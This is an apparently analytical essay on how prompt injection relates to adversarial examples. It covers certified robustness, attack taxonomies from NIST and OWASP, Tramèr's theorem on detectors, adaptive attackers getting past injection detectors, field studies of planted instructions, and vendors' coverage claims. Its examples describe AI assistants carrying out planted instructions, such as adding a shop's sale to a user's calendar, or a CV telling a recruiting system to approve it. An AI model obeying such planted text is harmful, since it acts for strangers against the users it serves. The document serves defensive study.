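A large lead for the winning class is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant, L, is known and small. Brau and colleagues show this with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network gave the right class a lead of 10.2, but the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified to keep its classification within a distance of about 0.24.

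Developers get a known constant by building the network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. This restricts what the network can learn and lowers its accuracy. Hu and colleagues scaled such networks up to two billion parameters, and the table gives their best results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated distance.

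| Test | Euclidean distance | Accuracy on ordinary images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These distances are very small. In an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a Euclidean distance of 36/255 is enough to change one value by 36 steps, or all of them by less than a tenth of a step each. The AutoAttack test lets every value change by up to four steps, which allows a Euclidean distance of up to 6.1, about 43 times as far. To get a guarantee over even the 36/255 distance, an owner would have to accept a model that mislabels 43% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

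On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's list reached 87.28% accuracy under attack at a distance of 0.5, while Hu and colleagues certified 55.8% accuracy at about 0.42. Part of this gap comes from how robustness was measured. A stronger attack might lower the first figure, and the second may be too low because a model can resist changes that the proof does not cover. The figures also come from different models, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of requiring a proof.

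Randomised smoothing can certify a model without redesigning it. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. The clearer the majority, the larger the changes to the input that the guarantee covers. The guarantee is probabilistic, with an error rate typically below 0.1%. Hu and colleagues, who favour the Lipschitz approach, think this is still too uncertain for security-critical uses. They also point out that smoothing takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image, so most published tests cover no more than 1,000 images.

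Some versions use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that these had the highest certified accuracy in its ImageNet comparison. The method it introduces was less accurate but 9 to 12 times faster, which may matter more to an owner who has to process every image as it arrives.

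A certificate shows that a model's label stays the same on all nearby images, but that label may be wrong. If a model confidently mistakes an unaltered stop sign for a speed limit sign, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, while real programs round their numbers. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable flaws in a widely cited certification program. The program certified one model as robust on 98.42% of test images, even though the auditors found many adversarial examples within the certified distance.

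Certificates are hardest to obtain for the models that prompt injection targets. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention, and a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified attention layers that have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of image networks.

They do cite a first step for text classifiers, in which Abad Rocamora and colleagues replaced Euclidean distance with edit distance. Such a certificate guarantees that the label will stay the same after, say, two edits to the text. It would not protect Ines from the music shop, which added a whole sentence.

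## Where prompt injection and adversarial examples overlap

The music shop's newsletter and an altered stop sign both reach a model as ordinary input, and both lead to a result the model's owner did not want. The newsletter is an input-content attack, which works through the statements or requests in the content. The altered sign is model-level evasion, which exploits how a model maps inputs to outputs and so needs no suspicious statement or request. Prompt injections are typically input-content attacks and adversarial examples are typically model-level evasion, but there are exceptions. A computer search can find text that steers a language model, much as it can find altered pixels that mislead a classifier, and that text may contain no recognisable request.

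### Asking an informed reader

In most cases, an attack is an input-content attack if an informed reader who knew what the user had authorised could recognise it by reading the content, and model-level evasion if not.

The reader has to know what Ines asked for, since the same sentence can be an order from her or an intrusion by a stranger. The reader also needs everything the model receives, in readable form. Hidden text counts as content too. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's AI system to approve it for interview. A recruiter looking at the page would miss the sentence, but anyone reading the extracted text would find it and know what it was for.

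Recognising an attack means being able to tell from the content what it is meant to make the model do, not just noticing something odd. Vassilev and colleagues count attempts to fool the identity-checking service ID.me as evasion. The service found more than 80,000 such attempts in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. A security guard would notice a mask, but it contains no request to the system. Whether it fools the system depends on how the system compares faces.

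The test only makes sense when the model has made a mistake. Suppose somebody emails Ines a false rehearsal time and her assistant summarises the email accurately. No reader could spot the lie from the text, but this isn't model-level evasion, because the sender deceived Ines and the model made no mistake.

Some attacks combine prompt injection with adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe indirect injections that include "execution triggers", text that a program has optimised to make the model carry out the planted instructions. A reader could recognise the instructions but not explain the trigger, so each needs its own defence.

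### Five cases and what a filter could notice

The table applies the test to five cases. The text scanner looks for instructions to a model. The anomaly check looks for input that differs from normal input and doesn't use a description of attacks.

| Case | Kind of attack | What a text scanner could notice | What an anomaly check could notice | What neither could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plainly worded planted request | Input-content | An instruction | Usually nothing | Whether the user authorised it |
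| A meaningless string found by optimisation | Model-level | The string, if it resembles known ones | Improbable text | What the string makes the model do |
| An image with readable instructions | Input-content | The words, after text extraction | Usually nothing | Whether the user authorised them |
| An image with imperceptible changes and the same effect | Model-level | Nothing | Often nothing | What the changes make the model do |
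| An email worded to pass a spam filter | Model-level | Nothing | Odd wording, if there is any | That the filter's label is wrong |

#### A plain request and a meaningless string

For text, a common anomaly measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text badly. If the model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each calculated from the tokens before it, the perplexity is

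exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ).

When every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The shop's sentence about its spring sale is ordinary English, like the rest of the newsletter, so its perplexity would be close to that of the sentences around it. A scanner has a better chance of catching it, though many of the detectors that Liu and Biswas tested missed such attacks. To establish that Ines didn't authorise the calendar entry, either kind of check must also receive her request, as the judge in SpanGuard does.

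A program finds the meaningless string by searching for text that pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour. Vassilev and colleagues describe such searches as similar to those that produce adversarial examples for classifiers. An informed reader could tell that the string did not belong in a newsletter, but not what it was for. It therefore counts as model-level evasion under the reader test, even though it is text in a prompt and can have the same effect as a planted instruction.

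A fixed list can catch an adversarial string only if somebody has already added it. Keeping a list is still worthwhile because some strings work with many prompts and on more than one model, which gives attackers a reason to reuse them. A learned detector might also flag a new string if its training data contained similar ones.

Perplexity is better suited to this case, but the result depends on the length of the passage scored. In a hypothetical example, each token of a 20-token string has a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the string alone has a perplexity of 20,000. If it sits among 480 ordinary tokens with probabilities of 1 in 20, the whole document has a perplexity of about 26, compared with 20 for the ordinary text alone. An owner would therefore do better to score short passages. But ordinary mail contains many serial numbers, booking references and tracking links, which also look improbable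 in isolation.

Vassilev and colleagues also note that an attacker can restrict the search to low-perplexity text. The anomaly check may then miss the attack, and if the text still states no request, a scanner has little to detect either.

#### Two images with the same effect

OWASP gives examples of both kinds of image. In one, someone sends a helpdesk assistant a screenshot containing an instruction, in small or faint text, to reveal a secret key. In the other, an attacker alters the pixels of a harmless-looking product photo so that the model responds with toxic language, as if it had been instructed to.

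The screenshot is an input-content attack because a person who enlarged it could read the instruction. Once software has extracted the words from the image, a text scanner can inspect them as it would the plain request. Enlarging the product photo would show only a product. Text extraction might return the brand name, and perplexity, as used here, applies to tokens, so it can't be used to check the photo's pixels.

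According to OWASP, anomaly checks for images are often ineffective against evasion because attackers make the altered input resemble normal input. A visible patch, such as a sticker on a sign, is easier to detect than tiny changes spread over the whole image.

OWASP also describes a check that distorts the input slightly, for example by compressing the image, and compares the model's results on the two versions. Light compression would probably leave the words in the screenshot readable, so the model could still follow them. But it might disrupt the carefully adjusted pixels of the photo, and a large difference between the two results would then be a warning. Comparing results is easier with a classifier, which returns a label, than with a language model, which can word its answer differently each time even for an untampered input.

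#### An email worded to pass a spam filter

Spam filters are among the oldest targets of adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues date the first demonstrations against linear spam filters to 2004, nine years before the work on adversarial examples for neural networks.

Suppose the seller of cheap violins chooses words that lead Ines's filter to label the advertisement as legitimate. The mistake comes from how the filter weighs the words, and the message contains no request to let it through. Anyone who reads the message can see that it is an advertisement, but recognising the right label does not make this an input-content attack.

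David C's example of a job applicant is a useful comparison because the recruiter's system also assesses documents. The applicant could try to get a CV approved by including an instruction to approve it, which is an input-content attack, or by finding out which harmless words raise the score and adding them for that reason alone, which is model-level evasion.

An attack on a large language model can also be evasion. OWASP gives the example of someone who changes a few words in an offensive message to get it past a forum's filter, and classes this as evasion even though the filter uses a large language model. Attackers can also make adversarial examples without optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them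 with simple image edits.

### Four classifications

Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue for NIST classes evasion as an attack on predictive AI and prompt injection as an attack on generative AI. The guide to input threats in OWASP's AI Exchange instead separates them by what the attacker supplies, which is manipulated data in evasion and manipulative instructions in prompt injection.

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. The current edition came out on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists all ten categories. They include prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and excessive agency, but none is called evasion or adversarial examples.

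The table shows where each case belongs under the three schemes, going by their definitions where they do not discuss the exact case.

| Case | NIST catalogue | OWASP guide to input threats | OWASP Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly worded planted request | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Meaningless string | Direct prompting attack or indirect prompt injection, depending on who supplies it | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
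| Image with readable instructions | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Image with imperceptible changes | Adversarial perturbation, discussed under multimodal models | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Email worded to pass a spam filter | Evasion | Evasion | No category |

The schemes classify the plain request the same way and differ most on the image with imperceptible changes. Vassilev and colleagues discuss such images among the open problems of multimodal models, which handle several kinds of input, such as pictures and text. OWASP's guide classifies the same image as prompt injection, although its own definition requires instructions and nobody could read one in the picture. To fit the image to that definition, the guide calls the effect of the pixels a "meta-instruction". In practice, OWASP counts anything that affects the model as an instruction would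 as prompt injection.

In its 2025 Top 10 entry on prompt injection, OWASP says the input need not be visible or readable to people. Respan, a software vendor, describes the 2026 definition the same way and says it includes images and audio. By that definition, the meaningless string and the altered photo are both prompt injections.

The categories in NIST's catalogue also overlap. In the section on evasion, Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that treated a request differently when one word was drawn in ASCII art. A chatbot is generative AI, and elsewhere the catalogue classes an attempt to get round a chatbot's restrictions as a direct prompting attack. The glossary also defines an adversarial example as a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior", which, read literally, covers the music shop's newsletter.

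MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has one technique for evading a model and another for prompt injection. OWASP's guide links its own two entries to these techniques. Vassilev and colleagues also mention an ATLAS case much like the spam example, in which researchers evaded a company's email protection system. ATLAS breaks an attack into steps and assigns a technique to each, so an attack that combines a planted instruction with an optimised string can fall under more than one technique.

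These differences matter because people look up defences by heading. OWASP's guide recommends adversarial training and input distortion for evasion. For prompt injection, it recommends filtering, human oversight and limits on what the model may do. A developer worried about altered photos would find that topic under prompt injection and could miss the defences against altered pixels. Someone using only the Top 10 would find no entry for a spam filter's errors, although the EU AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name.

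### The case for treating them as one problem

Some researchers regard prompt injection as an instance of the adversarial machine-learning problem. Nasr and colleagues take this position in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The argument has four steps:

1. A model calculates its output from patterns it learned in training, and for some inputs those patterns produce the wrong result.
2. An attacker controls part of the input.
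3. The attacker can try different inputs, by hand or with a program, until one produces the result they want.
4. A planted request is one of the inputs that can do this.

If all four are true, defenders should expect the same difficulties with prompt injection as with adversarial examples, including defences that work only against known attacks.

The best evidence for this view is that a search method from work on classifiers can produce meaningless strings that make a language model misbehave, even though they contain no readable request. If such a string and a polite sentence can both put an unwanted entry in Ines's calendar, it is reasonable to look for a common weakness.

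The newsletter only partly fits the formal definition of an adversarial example. It meets two conditions, because the right action is the same with or without the planted sentence (Ines authorised a summary), and the assistant's action changes when the sentence is there. But the definition also requires the change to be small, and the shop added a whole sentence with a new meaning. Counting the newsletter as an adversarial example means dropping the limit on distance, as the NIST glossary in effect does. That is a legitimate choice, but it gives up the guarantees that depend on a fixed distance.

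A more basic objection to treating prompt injection as a kind of adversarial example is that it can work without the model misreading its input. A vision model that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign has misread the sign, whereas Ines's assistant correctly interpreted the newsletter's text as a request for a calendar entry and created one.

### The case for a failure of separation

On the other view, prompt injection is a failure to keep instructions apart from data. David C argues for it from the way applications use language models:

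1. An application puts trusted instructions and untrusted material into the same prompt.
2. Its developers rely on the model not to take orders from the untrusted material.
3. The model does not enforce a boundary between the two.
4. The model can therefore interpret a planted request correctly and still carry it out, although nobody with the authority to do so has asked for it.

David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Ines's assistant is allowed to write to her calendar and the music shop isn't, so the shop gets the assistant to do it. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable".

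This explains the newsletter better than a misreading does. It also explains why better reading comprehension would not be enough to stop the attack, since a model has to understand a request to follow it. OWASP similarly compares direct prompt injection to social engineering, or manipulating people into giving access or information.

The meaningless string is harder to explain under the separation view, because it contains no instruction that the model could have mistaken for an authorised one. A defender of that view can reply that untrusted material still affected an action it should not have affected. But this reply treats anything that changes the model's behaviour as an "instruction", including a picture with altered pixels, so the explanation no longer depends on the model having read the content correctly.

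The two views also conflict less than they seem to. David C's third step, that the model enforces no boundary, is a claim about how the model computes its output, so someone who sees prompt injection as adversarial machine learning can accept it. Vassilev and colleagues combine the two positions. They include prompt injection in a catalogue of adversarial machine learning and trace many of these attacks to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. They liken this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a comparison that David C warns against.

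It matters more whether the boundary is learned or enforced. A developer can train a model to ignore instructions in tool outputs, but the model must then classify which text is an instruction, and it can make mistakes. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that also suggests a learned boundary can fail: if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The result does not show how hard such a prompt is to find, so training may still help a great deal.

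Removing the calendar tool enforces the boundary outside the model. As long as the surrounding program works properly, no wording or optimised string can add an entry.

### Which defences each view favours

If prompt injection is adversarial machine learning, defences against adversarial examples should help. Vassilev and colleagues describe SmoothLLM, a defence that borrows from randomised smoothing. It runs a language model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the outputs. This takes more computation and may make the answers worse. It seems most promising against attack strings that depend on their exact characters. It should do little against the newsletter, because changing a few letters in a polite request leaves its meaning intact.

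Limiting how often someone can use the model can also slow a search for adversarial inputs. OWASP calculates that an attack needing 10,000 attempts would take about 167 hours at one attempt per minute. But an attacker who searches on their own similar model needs no attempts on the target, and the music shop has to send its newsletter only once.

Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting adversarial examples is equivalent to classifying them robustly, which is the problem a detector is meant to avoid. The proof concerns adversarial examples for classifiers, so it does not show that detecting a plainly worded request is equally hard.

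If the problem is a failure of separation, the natural defence is to restrict what the model can do with untrusted material. David C recommends that while a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When Ines's assistant reads the newsletter, it would have only the music shop's rights, which do not include writing to her calendar. The rule works equally well against a meaningless string or an altered photo because it does not depend on anyone recognising the attack.

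The drawback is that Ines's assistant could no longer copy rehearsal dates from her mail into her calendar unless she approved each entry or gave particular senders permission to add them. The rule also doesn't stop her spam filter from mislabeling a message, which is harmful in itself, or a summary from repeating a planted falsehood as fact. To prevent harm from these errors, the model has to become more reliable or somebody has to check its output.

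The two sides largely agree on design. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that developers assume prompt injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input, and mention using several models with different permissions. OWASP sets out seven layers of protection. Only the first two, training the model and filtering its inputs and outputs, are meant to stop an injection from working. The other five limit the damage through human approval, automated checks on behaviour and increasingly narrow permissions. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

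David C and OWASP also agree on monitoring what the system does. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends looking for failed tool calls as an early sign. OWASP gives the example of an email summariser that suddenly tries to send a thousand messages. Checks like these can catch an unwanted action whether a readable sentence or altered pixels caused it, but they would miss a misleading summary, which involves no tool call.

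## Whether a detector can itself be deceived

An altered stop sign misleads a classifier, and a learned detector is a classifier too. The argument that an attacker can mislead it in the same way has three steps:

1. A learned detector is a model that calculates a score from its input.
2. Models of this kind misjudge some inputs, and an attacker can look for those inputs.
3. An application with a detector therefore contains two models open to attack, the detector and the target model.

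A detector that only blocks text does not make the target model easier to attack, because anything it lets through would have reached the model anyway. The risk is that the owner trusts the detector and gives the agent more freedom than they otherwise would.

When the detector is a language model, an attacker can also try to give it instructions. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 post by the security company Proofpoint, mentions a scam web page found by the research team Unit 42. The page's code contained text meant to persuade AI systems that review advertisements to approve it.

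### One text, two conditions

An attacker's text must both evade the detector and make the target model do what the attacker wants. If everything that made a text effective also raised its detector score, no text could do both.

The conditions need not conflict, as the music shop's newsletter shows. Ines's assistant added the sale to her calendar because the request was clear. Biswas found that detectors' scores depended mostly on how harmful the wording sounded, and a clear request can sound harmless.

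An attack is harder when its wording must both evade the detector and work on the target model. If the detector flags 90% of possible wordings and 90% of the rest fail against the target model, only one wording in 100 succeeds. But an attacker who tries 64 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance, has a 1 − 0.99⁶⁴ chance of at least one success, or about 47%.

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the two conditions overlap for fixed attacks. Fifteen models carried out tasks on web pages with planted instructions and, in a separate test, judged whether the same pages contained an injection. When a model had followed an injection, it flagged the page in the separate test 74% of the time, so a second check is useful even from the same model. Some of those flags mean little, however, because one of the models also flagged about two-thirds of the harmless pages.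 In the remaining 26% of cases, the model followed the injection and did not flag the page, so the attack met both conditions even though nobody had adapted it to do so.

### Tramèr's theorem

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial example is only slightly easier than labelling it correctly, even though a detector can reject an input without labelling it.

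Tramèr treats a detector as a classifier with one extra answer, "reject". The detector is robust on an ordinary input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either labels that input correctly or rejects it. A detector that rejects everything is not robust under this definition, because it must label x itself correctly.

The theorem states that anyone who has a detector robust at distance ε can construct a classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. Given an input z, the classifier works as follows:

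1. Run the detector on z. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives that input.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of x, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts z, the label is right, because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is bound to find something, because x is within range and the detector accepts x. The search might find a different input, x′, but then

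d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

So x′ is also within ε of x, and since the detector accepted it, its label must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect e errors in a message can correct e/2 of them.

This classifier is impractical because searching all the inputs near z is intractable when the detector is a neural network. The theorem is more useful as a check on published claims. Tramèr found that the results claimed for 12 of 14 adversarial-example detectors implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. For example, one detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%.

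Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the developers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks. Carlini and Wagner had already found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) that an attacker could get past all ten detectors they examined.

The implied results would be less surprising if a very slow robust classifier were much easier to build than a fast one. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether it is, but points to evidence that a shortage of training data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation. The classifier in the proof needs no more data than the detector. Certified results also fit the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4/255 per value, and a detector reached 37% for changes twice as large.

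### What the theorem means for text

The proof works for any distance that satisfies the inequality above. Edit distance satisfies it, so the theorem covers a spam filter that may decline to label a message, provided the changes to the message are small.

The theorem implies much less about prompt injection, because no detector meets its starting condition there. The music shop added a whole sentence, which might be 100 characters long. With 100 edits, somebody could also turn a genuine email about a rehearsal into a genuine email about the rent. No detector could be robust on both emails at that distance, because it would have to accept both and give them different answers.

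Tramèr notes that the proof also does not cover adversarial patches, such as stickers on a sign, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the inequality.

The theorem is still a reason to doubt that detection is the easy part of the problem, but the case against relying on injection detectors has to rest on experiments.

### Why a static detection rate is an upper bound

An adaptive attacker can use the wording from a static test or any other wording with the same goal. The attacker has no reason to change wording that the detector misses, but can look for a replacement when the detector catches it. Adapting can therefore increase the number of attacks the detector misses.

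Liu's static detection rates are therefore upper bounds. Horizon-Labs caught 82.2% of AgentDojo's attacks, and its owner should expect it to catch at most that share from attackers with the same goals who adapt to it.

This reasoning holds only if the tested wording works on the target model. If the model would have ignored it, the detector's miss does no harm, and the static rate may understate the protection. The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Everyday attackers may write cruder text than the benchmark contains, and a detector could catch more of it.

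The bound does not show how far the rate will fall. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. These rates count only attacks that also influenced the target model, so this second condition did not keep them low.

### What attackers in the wild do

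Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with ample computing power. Most planted instructions that researchers have found on the web seem to come from people who put in much less effort.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the instructions in their collection simply tell the model to abandon its task for another. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data, while about 4,100 were attempts by website owners and others to protect their content from AI systems. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, the highest success rate was 8%, for a small model that received the page as plain text. The rate was about 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

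Google did not find a significant number of advanced attacks in its search and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted recent research at scale. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated.

Chen and colleagues collected 32,187 injections that a browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. In about a quarter of their full benchmark, which also includes older examples, the injection and the page have no language in common. In most of these cases the injection is in English and the page is not, which suggests that many people paste ready-made text. When they replayed a sample unchanged against seven agents, between 0.5% and 4% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent.

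A detector can do well against such material. Chen and colleagues trained a small one that caught about 98% of the test injections in HTML pages, with a false-positive rate of 1.35%, though it had the advantage of training on part of the same benchmark.

Criminals are showing more interest in prompt injection. Proofpoint found tools on sale from about $150 a month that generate emails, PDFs, web pages and calendar invitations with planted instructions. It considers the tools experimental and thinks most criminals still target people because that works well. In *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Underhill (2026) noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widely used.

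Security companies have also found cases outside the criminal forums. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. In October, Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reported that Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their users.

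The three web studies would probably miss an attacker who had learned to avoid the kinds of filters used to collect their examples. Google started from known phrases, as did Khodayari and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues started from pages that a classifier or a set of regular expressions had flagged. We therefore can't conclude from these studies that careful attackers are rare, although they are good evidence that careless attackers are common.

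### Limits on attempts and feedback

An adaptive attacker needs repeated attempts, and the number of attempts greatly affects the success rate. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, tested language models in 21 scenarios. Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, rising to between 8.3% and 19.0% after 15 rounds of adaptation.

When Chen and colleagues allowed up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks, the success rate rose to 31% against the most resistant of their seven agents and 95% against the least resistant. Attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, succeeded less often than attacks on the agent's answer (8% versus 41% for the most resistant agent). These attacks were on target models, not detectors, but repeated attempts also help an attacker against a detector.

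The music shop has few chances to learn which attacks work on Ines's assistant. It sends perhaps one newsletter a week and cannot see her calendar, so it doesn't know whether the last one worked. The application also doesn't need to reveal a detector's score to anyone outside. But some detectors are free to download, and an attacker can study a private copy without sending Ines anything.

Published tests differ widely in how much feedback they assume the attacker gets. Shire and Kim assume an attacker who gets none and does not adapt. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) studies detectors that use a model's internal calculations. Its attacks adapt to the target model's behaviour, but the attacker never sees the detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker the detector's output. They also report that human attackers succeeded with only limited feedback, so withholding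 scores helps but is not a complete defence.

### Alarms during an attack

A detector can be useful even if an attacker would eventually get past it, because failed attempts may raise alarms. If it flags half of an attacker's attempts, and the results are independent, the chance that ten attempts all pass unnoticed is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. An owner could also block a sender after several flags.

This works only if the attacker experiments on the live system and somebody responds to the alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a single flag is weak evidence. Several flags on different messages from one new sender are stronger evidence, unless the messages all contain the same harmless phrase that triggers the detector.

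Nasr and colleagues accept much of this. They call detectors "useful—but limited". In their view, detectors are useful because they are fairly easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated attacks.

### Other defences against adaptive attackers

Some filters have an easier task than recognising every possible injection. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an attacker that tried to extract secrets from the model's prompt, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked each answer before the user received it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

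This filter had a large advantage because its owner knew which secrets to look for. Ines's scanner has no such list, since a calendar entry is harmful only if she did not want it. The result supports checking outputs for specific, known information, but it provides little evidence about detecting planted instructions in incoming mail.

Other defences check an agent's proposed actions against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defences against attackers who know the rules and adapt to them. In June 2026, the paper described it as still unknown whether the defences would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

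## What a claim of coverage can support

A coverage claim, such as "our AI is protected against adversarial attacks", states that a product or control addresses a named class of threat. Vendors make these claims to buyers, who repeat them to customers and auditors. A claim can be true of the test behind it and still mislead, usually because it leaves out one of the test's conditions.

### Five parts of a claim

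A reader needs to know which model the scanner protects, which channels it inspects, which class of attack it looks for, what kind of attacker the test assumed, and how often the scanner flags harmless input.

The model comes first because many companies run several. If a scanner sits in front of only one, "our AI is protected" is true of that model, but most readers will assume it applies to the others. The version matters too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes prompt injection tests on that model. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The 5.1 results are some evidence about 5.2, but a claim about 5.2 requires tests of that version.

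In the same system card's injection tests, as in Anthropic's products, a classifier that blocks a request can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in place of Fable 5.1. That is the right way to test a product, but a developer whose application lacks this fallback would be wrong to attribute the results to Fable 5.1 alone.

A channel is a route by which material reaches the model, such as typed messages, tool outputs or the contents of a screen. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that attack success differed by channel for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have replaced. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Quoting only the coding result would be truthful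 but would leave out that attackers could often hijack the model through another channel.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 differ by channel in a similar way. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the model rarely failed when attacks came through the chat but failed more often when they came through tools and external content.

"Adversarial attacks" is too broad a name for the attack class, because it could mean a planted request or an altered photograph, and the four classifications would sort such attacks differently. Even "prompt injection" can be too broad. The prompt-shield rules that Munirathinam tested caught a far higher share of explicit overrides than of subtler indirect injections. A vendor could advertise the higher figure as a detection rate for prompt injection without saying anything false about the test.

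The reader needs to know whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive and how many attempts the attacker had. On the graphical interface, the success rate against Opus 4.6 reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt without safeguards and 57.1% with them. An owner can't calculate these figures from the single-attempt rate. If attempts were independent, a single-attempt rate of 17.8% would grow to 1 − 0.822¹⁰, or about 86%, after ten attempts. The measured rate was still below that after 200, presumably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

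The false-positive rate is the easiest part of a coverage claim for vendors to omit, because a detection rate looks complete without it. PIGuard, for example, caught most of AgentDojo's attacks at its default threshold but very few once Liu limited the false-positive rate to 1%. A vendor could advertise either detection rate, so a buyer needs the false-positive rate that goes with it.

### An insurer with three models

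Suppose a car insurer uses three models. A chat assistant answers customers' questions, reads the documents they upload and can book repairs at partner garages. A second model estimates the cost of damage from photographs. A third calculates a fraud score for each claim from the claim form, and staff investigate claims with high scores.

The insurer has bought a text scanner that combines a list of known phrases with a learned detector. It runs the scanner only on the messages customers type into the chat. It tells customers on its website that "AI threat detection protects our claims service against adversarial attacks".

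| Threat | Coverage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer types a phrase that is on the scanner's list | Covered | The list gives the same result for the same text every time |
| A customer types a politely worded instruction to book a repair outside the policy | Partly covered | The scanner reads the message, but the learned detector misses some wordings |
| A customer pastes in a meaningless string that a program has optimised | Partly covered | The detector may flag a string like those in its training data, but probably not a new kind |
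| An uploaded repair invoice contains an instruction to the assistant | Not covered | The scanner does not read uploaded documents |
| A picture sent in the chat contains a written instruction | Not covered | The scanner does not read images |
| Somebody alters the pixels of a photograph so that a scratch looks expensive to the damage model | Not covered | No scanner checks the damage model's input, and the photograph contains no instruction |
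| A claimant chooses details that lower the fraud score | Not covered | The claim form never reaches the scanner, and the details are not instructions |
| Somebody puts falsely labelled claims into the fraud model's training data | Not covered | The attack happens before the model scores its first real claim |

The scanner fully covers only phrases already on its list, which a careful attacker would avoid. The two models that most influence payouts, the damage model and the fraud score, have no scanner.

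Some of the gaps would take little work to narrow. Scanning uploaded documents would make the repair invoice "partly covered", and extracting text from pictures would do the same for the written instruction. But no extension of a text scanner would help with the altered photograph or the fraud score, because neither contains an instruction to find.

The table leaves out one obvious fraud, in which a claimant sends a genuine photograph of somebody else's damaged car. The damage model could estimate the damage correctly. The insurer would need to check the number plate, and neither a scanner nor a more robust model would replace that check.

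"Not covered" also describes only the scanner, not the whole company. If a mechanic inspects every car before the insurer makes a large payment, an altered photograph may gain the attacker very little. The insurer can mention this protection, but it should credit the mechanic. The sentence on its website credits the scanner with protecting the entire claims service.

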